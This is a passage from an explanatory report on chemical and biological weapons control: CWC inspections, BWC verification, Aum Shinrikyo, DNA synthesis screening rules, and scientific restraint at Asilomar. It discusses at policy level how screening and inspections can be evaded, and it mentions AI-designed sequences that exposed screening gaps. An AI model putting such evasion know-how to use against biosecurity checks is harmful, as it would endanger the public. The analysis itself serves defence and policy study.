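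People can argue about purposes, which weakens this kind of ban. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held hundreds of hostages, and well over a hundred hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement, which the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. The convention's members did not decide until 2021, by a divided vote, that spraying such chemicals at people is inconsistent with law enforcement.

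Equipment raises a similar problem. When Switzerland joined the BWC, it reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the ban covers. The United States objected that coverage depends on whether the equipment's design shows that it could have no use other than germ warfare, or that it was intended for that use. The ICRC notes that few weapons or devices would meet that test.

### Schedules, declarations and inspections

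The CWC supports its broad ban with lists of chemicals and with inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague employs the inspectors and has 193 member countries, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Each government collects figures from its own companies and sends them to the OPCW. A new member has 30 days to make its first declaration, according to *Information About the Convention* from India's National Authority CWC.

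The lists, called schedules, group chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful industry needs them. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with "little or no peaceful purpose", according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student diplomats. The thresholds below are amounts per site per year.

| Category | Example | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
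| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Above 100 g for research or medicine | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | Above 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | Above 200 tonnes |

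A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as testing gas masks. The thresholds for reporting and inspection don't determine what is legal, since even a gram of an unlisted chemical is a weapon if somebody keeps it to poison people.

Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year out of roughly 5,000 that were open to inspection. That averages about one visit per site every 20 years, though inspectors go to the riskier plants more often. They can also send samples to a network of independent laboratories. According to the WFUNA handbook, these laboratories must keep passing proficiency tests to stay in the network.

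Routine inspections only cover sites that a government has declared, but any CWC member can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member country, which cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and with 31 votes. The accused country may cover sensitive equipment and can keep inspectors outside the disputed site for up to 108 hours after they land. That is long enough to move documents, but probably not to remove every chemical trace from a factory.

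No country has requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and it may expose the spy or satellite that supplied the evidence. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and makes the suspect look innocent. After the Salisbury attack, Britain invited the OPCW to analyse samples on British soil but did not ask it to search for a laboratory in Russia.

### Phosgene in a plastics factory

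Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War. Manufacturers now use it to make mattress foam and polycarbonate, the clear plastic in safety goggles.

A factory that makes 50,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and turns it into plastic on the same site is above the 30-tonne threshold, so the company reports to its government, which reports to the OPCW. The company can give a range, in this case 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes, instead of an exact figure. The factory is also above 200 tonnes, so the OPCW may select it for inspection. The inspectors must give five days' notice and normally stay for no more than 24 hours. They check that the plant matches its declaration and that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. If the company sold phosgene to a buyer in one of the few countries outside the CWC, that country's government would have to certify what the buyer wanted it for.

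Suppose the manager puts one tonne into artillery shells. Only that tonne is a chemical weapon, even though the gas is the same as the rest and the amount is far below every threshold.

Inspectors would not discover this from the figures, because the reporting range is 90,000 tonnes wide. By comparison, armies released about 124,000 tonnes of poison gas in the whole of the First World War, and nuclear inspectors worry about 8 kg of plutonium. The CWC's inspectors have to look for physical signs, such as equipment for filling shells, and otherwise depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. They may never visit a factory that buys phosgene but doesn't make it, because the Schedule 3 declaration rules cover producers and international trade but not domestic customers.

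These loose rules still make a large secret arsenal harder to build. A military programme needs a lot of material, trained workers, filling plants and storage, all of which have to stay hidden for years.

### The end of the declared stockpiles, and Syria

The CWC entered into force in 1997. Eight countries eventually declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American, and OPCW inspectors watched them destroy it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. No other treaty has led to the verified destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction. Giving up the weapons was easier because many generals had come to see them as awkward to store and of limited use against well-equipped troops.

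Syria showed how much a declaration can leave out. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with nerve agent hit Ghouta, a district outside Damascus. The attack killed more than 1,400 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's report on the OPCW's 2026 conference, although other counts are lower. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the CWC and declared 26 sites, and other countries helped remove and destroy about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW now has reason to suspect about 100 more sites, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

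The attacks continued after Syria joined. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports that several investigations found Syrian forces responsible for attacks with sarin and chlorine barrel bombs that killed or injured thousands of people. Syria and Russia denied this. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint inquiry that had been naming those responsible, and OPCW members responded by voting to let the organisation name the perpetrators itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any member, though i24NEWS calls the punishment largely symbolic.

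Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. By January 2026 they had made eight trips to 23 sites, Syria's delegate told the Security Council (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). In May they found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. OPCW members restored Syria's vote in July, and in August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. In early November an OPCW team identified more equipment that probably belonged to the old programme. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that Syria wants a joint timetable for the remaining inspections.

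So the inspectors had been right to doubt Assad's declaration, but it took a revolution to give them access. No member requested a challenge inspection in the 11 years before the revolution.

There have been violations elsewhere too. In 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent. The OPCW has also found CS, a tear gas, in samples from the front line in Ukraine, though it did not say who had used it. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. Together, these cases have caused much less harm than gas did in the First World War or the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the CWC, because most armies have also had little reason to use gas.

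### Why the BWC has no inspectors

The BWC is older and much weaker. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists 189 members on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*, but the treaty has no organisation like the OPCW. A support unit of about four people in Geneva handles the paperwork. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

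Negotiators left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union opposed them. The United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969. American officials considered such weapons unreliable in war, so they saw little risk in accepting a treaty they could not verify.

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). A supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, founded in the early 1970s, ran much of it, and tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Defectors later revealed the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating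 too, and the BWC gave neither side a way to check.

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections. Under the draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories and accepted occasional visits, with a fuller investigation if someone alleged a violation. The administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft in July 2001, a decision that Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, says upended seven years of talks. American negotiators argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose commercial secrets and the country's research into defences. Most other governments had been prepared to continue, but they did not want a protocol without the United States.

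A few months later somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before any trial. Responsible Statecraft calls the case unresolved. If the FBI was right, the spores came from a laboratory whose work the BWC permits because its purpose is protective.

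### Can anyone verify biology?

Sceptics' first objection is that quantity thresholds like the CWC's are nearly useless for biological weapons, because germs multiply. Plutonium does not, so an inspector's count is still informative days later. With enough food and tank space, 20 doublings turn a gram of bacteria into a tonne, so a government could keep a tiny stock and grow the rest when it wanted a weapon. The ability to multiply also makes some germs more dangerous than any chemical. Nerve agents harm the people they reach, while an infectious disease can spread far beyond the place of release.

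False alarms are another problem, because thousands of institutions do legitimate work that could also serve a weapons programme. Suppose that five out of 10,000 laboratories are hiding weapons work, and that an inspection flags 80% of the guilty laboratories and 2% of the innocent ones. Inspectors who visited all of them would flag four guilty laboratories and about 200 innocent ones, so only about 2% of the flagged laboratories would be guilty. If they then ran a second, independent check on the flagged laboratories, about three guilty and four innocent ones would remain. However, the second check would not be independent if innocent laboratories were flagged for a lasting reason, such as making a vaccine against anthrax.

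Supporters of verification reply that it can be useful without being certain. With the same 80% chance of detecting each site, inspectors would have a 99% chance of flagging at least one site in a secret programme with three. The Soviet programme had dozens. Inspections are therefore more promising against a large military effort than against one laboratory, and the dispute depends partly on how small a dangerous programme can be.

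Both sides can cite Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors repeatedly visited a plant called Al Hakam, which Iraq said made animal feed. They suspected the plant but could not prove anything from its equipment. In 1995 they worked out that Iraq had imported tonnes more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Iraq had no believable explanation and soon admitted producing germ weapons, including at Al Hakam. Inspectors can therefore find a biological programme through its purchases, but in Iraq it took them four years, even with post-war powers that no government would accept voluntarily.

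In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would help enforce the BWC through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged BWC members to worry less about the details and use the political opening. That December, American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva. The topics listed on its flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), included "What exactly is AI?" and how AI might contribute to verification.

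The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*, a commentary by a specialist in these weapons, is sceptical because a real initiative would have come with a concept note or working paper. The scepticism seems reasonable. Software could compare trade records, scientific papers and satellite images far faster than people can, and might catch a discrepancy like Iraq's sooner. But it would need data that governments are not obliged to provide, and people would still have to inspect sites in person.

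### The talks in late 2026

BWC members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group to suggest ways of strengthening the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so one country can block any decision. A session in December 2025 ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025).

The next-to-last session took place in Geneva in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, describes it in detail. On the first morning, delegates refused to confirm several passages that they had already accepted in private, and the Brazilian chairman ended the meeting early. They made more progress in small groups, and by the end of the week they had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally.

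That percentage makes the talks look closer to success than they are. Countries may withdraw their agreement to every paragraph if the whole report fails, and the remaining passages include the hardest ones. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse to sell equipment and germs, while some importing countries want to challenge refusals. This dispute is decades old. The BWC promises its members an exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, much as the NPT promises nuclear technology. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States questioned whether verification arrangements should be legally binding, a year after Trump promised to lead enforcement of the treaty.

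The draft would set up one body to advise on science and another to organise international cooperation. It would refer verification to a further working group, so even a full agreement would not create inspectors. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that the new bodies will only matter if governments give them money and experts.

The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and a conference of all members will consider the result in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 agreement, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that the process "risks imploding" if they fail. Guthrie reports that some delegates already wonder whether to work through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. The protocol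 bans the use of germ weapons but not their possession, so relying on it might improve investigations of attacks but would do little about secret laboratories.

Guthrie also argues that the BWC deserves much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. The norm against them is strong, since no government today admits to having any. But biological weapons act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side, so many governments might have avoided them even without the treaty.

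### Aum Shinrikyo

Both treaties are agreements between governments, but private groups can also seek these weapons. The most serious attempt so far was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that Shoko Asahara founded in the 1980s. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia, and some estimates of its wealth reach a billion dollars. Its members included chemists, physicists and doctors. Asahara preached that a final war was coming and that only his followers would survive it. After voters rejected all of the sect's candidates in the 1990 general election, he turned to mass killing, apparently to fulfil his prophecy and to get rid of enemies.

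The sect first tried to produce biological weapons, botulinum toxin and anthrax. It released what it made in and around Tokyo several times between 1990 and 1995, with no confirmed deaths. In the best-documented anthrax attempt, in 1993, it used a harmless strain that vets give to animals as a vaccine.

The sect was more successful with chemical weapons. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, partly to kill judges who were hearing a case against the sect. The attack killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five Tokyo underground trains. Thirteen people died, another victim died of her injuries in 2020, and more than 5,000 went to hospital. The sect had planned to make about 70 tonnes of sarin in a factory that cost an estimated $30 million, but the factory never worked properly, and total output was probably a few dozen kilograms.

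Aum had a lot of money but achieved little of what it wanted, partly because Asahara chose people for loyalty more than for relevant experience. Few of them had run an industrial process, and secrecy kept them from asking outsiders for help. Asahara was impatient and moved them from one weapon to another, and accidents kept interrupting the work. The sect prepared the Tokyo attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid within days, and both the sarin and the method of release were poor. Money and published science were not enough without practical skill, which was scarcer in biology than in chemistry. A single case cannot show how the next group would do, especially one with better advice or more patience. Aum's failed biological program also used the techniques of the early 1990s.

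The treaties did almost nothing to stop it. The CWC was not yet in force, and Japan had no law specifically against making sarin. Japan had belonged to the BWC since 1982 and had made germ weapons a crime, but the police did not know anyone was breaking that law.

Even if the CWC had been in force, routine inspections would probably have missed the sect. It would not have declared its factory, and it bought ingredients through front companies inside Japan, where the rules on international trade did not apply. A challenge inspection would have required another government to suspect a religious commune near Mount Fuji. The treaty would most likely have helped through a national law against making sarin. Neighbours complained about fumes from the sect's compound in the summer of 1994, and that autumn police found traces in the soil that pointed to sarin. Such a law would have given them a clear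 reason to search the compound months before the Tokyo attack, though they might still have hesitated because they were cautious about a legally recognised religion.

Japan banned the production of sarin within weeks of the attack and ratified the CWC the same year. In 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 required every country, including those outside the treaties, to outlaw private chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These laws let police act before anyone is hurt, but only if someone notices the purchases or the smell.

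## Synthetic DNA: screening orders and customers

A company that sells synthetic DNA can spot a suspicious order before making the DNA. Biologists who need a gene often paste its sequence into a supplier's website instead of extracting the gene from an organism. The supplier builds the DNA chemically and mails it to them. Laboratories buy DNA and RNA (nucleic acids) for work on drugs, crops and diagnostic tests. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a guide from the Washington think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" in the biological threat chain. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and few companies make long, complex pieces of it.

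### From the website to the parcel

Software first compares the order with databases of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025), a guide to the American rules of the time, told suppliers to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. They could use commercial, open-source or in-house software. If nothing matches and the customer raises no other concern, the order goes into production.

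If an ordered sequence matches a listed organism, a specialist reviews it. Related organisms share much of their DNA, so a piece of a dangerous virus may have nothing to do with what makes the virus dangerous. The Johns Hopkins guide let suppliers exempt sequences that match a listed organism but pose no known risk.

If the match still looks worrying, the supplier investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use, according to *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* by Gammack, an executive at a DNA company. For example, if a university group developing a vaccine orders a gene from a listed virus, the software should flag the order. The reviewer then finds the group's earlier papers, confirms with the university that the project exists, and releases the order. If the same order came from a new company that couldn't explain its work, the reviewer would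 refuse it and might tell the police.

So a supplier applies the BWC's test of purpose, but to each order individually. Judging purpose is the least standardised part of the process, because software compares sequences the same way every time, while staff have to assess customers using emails, phone calls and common sense.

### Ten malicious orders in a million

Most flagged orders are harmless even if the software is very accurate. As an illustration, suppose that suppliers receive a million orders, ten of them malicious, and that the software catches 95% of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Suppose also that human reviewers then clear 95% of the harmless flagged orders, but mistakenly clear 10% of the malicious ones.

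| | Malicious orders | Harmless orders | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by software | 9.5 on average | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Still suspicious after review | 8.6 on average | About 50 | 15% |

The screening software classifies 99.9% of orders correctly, but fewer than 1% of the orders it flags are malicious. As with inspections of biology laboratories, this happens because harmless cases far outnumber malicious ones, here by about 100,000 to one.

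If each review costs $100 in staff time, reviewing about 1,010 orders costs $101,000, or 10 cents for each order received and about $12,000 for each malicious order stopped. But the cost depends heavily on the false-flag rate, so stricter screening can be expensive even if the software is free. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of harmless orders, reviewing those 50,000 orders would cost $5 million, or $5 for each order received.

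Reviewers may also stop paying attention. In this example, a reviewer who handles ten flagged orders a day would see a malicious one about every two weeks. If only one order in ten million were malicious, which seems more realistic, the same reviewer would see one every four or five years.

Screening at this level would still miss some attackers. If the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that the software misses at least one of the ten malicious orders. The chance that at least one gets through rises to 79% when reviewers' mistakes are included. A missed order would not necessarily lead to disaster, because someone who gets the DNA may still be unable to use it, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures with germs suggest. False alarms are also easier to tolerate here than in weapons inspections, where they would put a government under suspicion. A supplier's false alarm delays a parcel and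 means a scientist has to send an email.

### Why careful suppliers lose business

Suppliers run the checks and mostly pay for them, though they can pass some of the cost on to customers. They started before any government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the effort back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. By the mid-2000s private organisations had written screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. In 2006 the *Guardian* showed that the checks were patchy by ordering a short fragment of smallpox DNA by post. In 2009 leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

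Gammack calls the result "largely an honor system". A company that screens has to pay reviewers, delay some orders and occasionally turn away revenue. A competitor that doesn't screen avoids the expense and delays, and can take the orders that the first company refused. Everyone benefits when screening stops an attack, but only the supplier pays for it, so markets provide too little screening.

Falling prices make the disadvantage worse. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, an older report, points out that screening takes a growing share of a supplier's costs as synthesis gets cheaper. For example, $5 of screening adds 1% to a $500 order but 10% to a $50 order.

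*Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology when the industry was younger, argued for voluntary guidelines because regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology changes. That complaint is fair, but voluntary guidance can be slow too. The US government issued its first guidance in 2010 and did not publish a revision until 2023.

Many suppliers now want a law that binds their competitors as well. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal requirement would give an advantage to companies that meet the standard, while those that refused would lose access to the world's largest market. That advantage is also a reason for some caution, because established companies already have the software and staff to comply with a new rule more easily than small newcomers can. *Nucleic acid synthesis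 screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests, among the risks.

Support extends well beyond the industry. Biologists, security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), which called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed it too. ChinaTalk also notes that the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers, which probably made it easier for the AI companies to agree.

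### The rules in late 2026

No US federal law requires DNA suppliers in general to screen their orders. The government has relied on advice and on its power as a funder of research. The *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), from the Department of Health and Human Services, sets voluntary baseline standards for companies.

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a 2024 White House framework under which institutions with federal money could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and customers. The framework's first stage was due on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

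The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has verified
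- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The verified screeners will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

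These penalties are severe for a university but don't affect someone who has no grant. By one estimate, about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and an attacker wouldn't need to be a researcher. Suppliers that serve customers both with and without federal funding may screen everyone because running two systems is awkward, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to join.

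NIST also has to keep the standards current. AI-designed sequences have exposed gaps in screening software, which developers then updated. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* sensibly concludes that passing a test today does not show that a system will be safe in a year, so maintenance needs funding. But the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on American specialists' reactions to the policy, 王方 (2026) writes that Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money.

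A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Sponsors would have to reintroduce the legislation, because unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Gammack mentions a California bill with similar aims but worries that companies could easily avoid a patchwork of state rules.

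The United Kingdom published screening guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024, but suppliers face no penalties for ignoring it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty in the European Union. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it.

| Instrument | Kind of rule | Whom it covers |
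|---|---|---|
| US health department guidance, 2023 | Advice | Suppliers, customers and makers of benchtop machines |
| US national policy, November 2026 | Funding condition | Federal grant recipients, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| S. 3741 in the US Senate | Bill | All gene synthesis companies |
| UK guidance, 2024 | Advice | Suppliers and customers |
| EU Biotech Act, December 2025 | Proposed law | Suppliers in the EU market |

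Binding laws do cover narrower matters. For example, the United States, the EU and Britain all require licences to export genetic material from certain dangerous pathogens. But these export rules do not cover how a supplier should handle a suspicious domestic order.

### Suppliers that do not screen

Customers can also buy DNA from countries with weaker rules. About 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, which wants the US and China to discuss screening in their talks on AI. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without advertising it. Zakaria and colleagues think poorer countries often lack rules because their governments haven't considered the problem, not because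 they oppose screening.

IFP estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully. It argues that coverage need not reach 100% as long as attackers can't tell who screens. If 80% of suppliers screened perfectly, an attacker who chose one at random would have an 80% chance of being refused. But an attacker who could keep trying without consequence would, in five random attempts, have a 67% chance of finding a supplier that did not screen. If suppliers report refusals, the first one could prompt an investigation. The case for settling for 80% therefore depends on suppliers reporting to the authorities and on the authorities responding quickly.

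Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of companies will screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers will identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% refers only to companies that screen, barely meeting both targets would mean that 72% of all suppliers could catch a dangerous order.

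Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers uncertain about who screens. The new American policy may make this harder, since scientists need to know which suppliers are certified. This should matter less if many uncertified suppliers also screen.

Mehta and Hopkins suggest that foreign companies may adopt screening to meet American requirements for market access, even where local law doesn't require it. For now those requirements apply only to purchases by federally funded researchers, so the incentive is weaker than it would be under a law covering every sale.

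### Machines on the laboratory bench

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA inside the customer's laboratory, so the customer doesn't have to order it from an outside company. The main chance to check the customer comes when the machine is sold, years before it makes some of its sequences.

One solution is to build screening into the DNA synthesis machine. Under the 2024 framework, manufacturers were asked to include screening as thorough as a supplier's, with regular updates, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *FAQs*. The 2026 policy is stricter. NTI reports that a machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

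The policy does not cover machines sold before its rules take effect. 王方 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers this a serious gap, because the government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but doesn't require it. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural pandemics too.

IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* recommends security certification for the machines and a standard process for screening sales of the chemicals they use. A laboratory buys a machine once but keeps needing chemicals, so screening those sales would give suppliers repeated chances to check on the customer. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that, as far as they could tell, nobody worked full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers. They also accept that screening could become less robust as technology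 advances, and say they would shift their efforts elsewhere if it did.

### Checking an order without reading it

Encryption can keep a customer's design private during screening, as in Nielsen's example. It can also hide the screening service's list of dangerous sequences, which could help an attacker if published. IFP says modern cryptography could allow central screening even for machines not connected to a network.

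SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, uses a method based on the fact that the order in which you apply two powers makes no difference. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The customer's or supplier's computer converts a stretch of the order into a number, h. It disguises h by raising it to a secret random power, r, and sends the result, hʳ, to the screening service.
2. The service raises that number to its own secret power, k, and sends back the result.
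3. The first computer removes r, which leaves hᵏ. It sends this to a database where every sequence on the hazard list has already been through the same power k, and the database looks for a match.

The computers keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, which makes it practically impossible to work backwards to the secret powers. In a small example with the prime 23, if h is 4 and r is 5, then 4⁵ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 12. The service receives only the 12. If k is 3, the service calculates 12³ and returns the remainder, 3. The computer then raises 3 to the ninth power, which undoes the fifth power with this prime, and gets a remainder of 18. That is the same remainder as 4³ leaves, so the computer has obtained hᵏ without revealing h or learning k.

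In practice, several servers each hold part of k. Otherwise the database operator could run guesses through the same calculation until one matched a customer's order.

This privacy mostly protects orders that do not match. In the million-order example, about 999,000 would pass without anyone at the screening service reading them, but somebody would still have to look at the other thousand or so and perhaps ask the customers to explain. A secret hazard list is also harder for outside scientists to correct because they can't read it. Testers have to submit trial orders and see which ones it flags, a job the new American policy gives to NIST.

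## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria: restraint by scientists

Biologists have twice asked colleagues to hold back from a line of research before it had harmed anyone. In the 1970s they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, and later resumed them under rules that scientists largely designed. Since 2024, a group of biologists has argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Influenza researchers also paused some of their work in 2012, but only after they had done the experiments that raised concern.

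### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. A colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria got into people, and Berg put off the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a fairly easy way to splice DNA and copy it in bacteria, so many other laboratories would soon be able to do similar experiments.

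In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated the risks that worried them. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause.

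About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They argued for three days about which experiments were dangerous. On the last evening, lawyers explained that scientists could be sued if their work made someone ill, which seems to have helped the participants reach agreement. The next morning, nearly all the participants backed a plan to replace the pause with containment matched to the estimated risk.

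Containment could be physical, from an ordinary laboratory bench up to a sealed building with airlocks, or biological, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed stricter containment of both kinds, and scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous ones.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the plan into detailed guidelines in June 1976. For example, a researcher who wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria could use either a laboratory of the highest security level with weakened bacteria, or a laboratory one level lower with bacteria whose weakness had also been confirmed by animal tests. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money, though companies generally said they would follow them.

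NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978 onwards, as tests showed that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut and that mice did not become infected when they ate bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. By the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the episode as a mistake, though by then he knew how the tests had turned out. The pause lasted about seven months, and the stricter rules did not stop scientists from producing human insulin in bacteria by 1978.

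### What the organisers of Asilomar left out

The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which probably made it easier to agree in four days. But Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building up Biopreparat, its secret weapons organisation. The voluntary pause among university scientists did not stop Biopreparat's researchers from later engineering germs to resist antibiotics, which is close to the first kind of experiment that Berg's letter had asked people to postpone.

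Critics also objected that the experts had decided largely among themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and an engineer, to review them. After several months the board recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, a result close to NIH's own rules. Involving the public delayed the experiments but did not lead to the ban that many scientists had feared.

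The guidelines are still in force half a century later. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy covering all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins. The present guidelines apply to research that uses recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA, so they cover much harmless work and can miss deadly natural pathogens. The new policy would also cover privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money. The public comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH has not yet issued a final version.

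### Life in mirror image

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but you cannot rotate one to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones.

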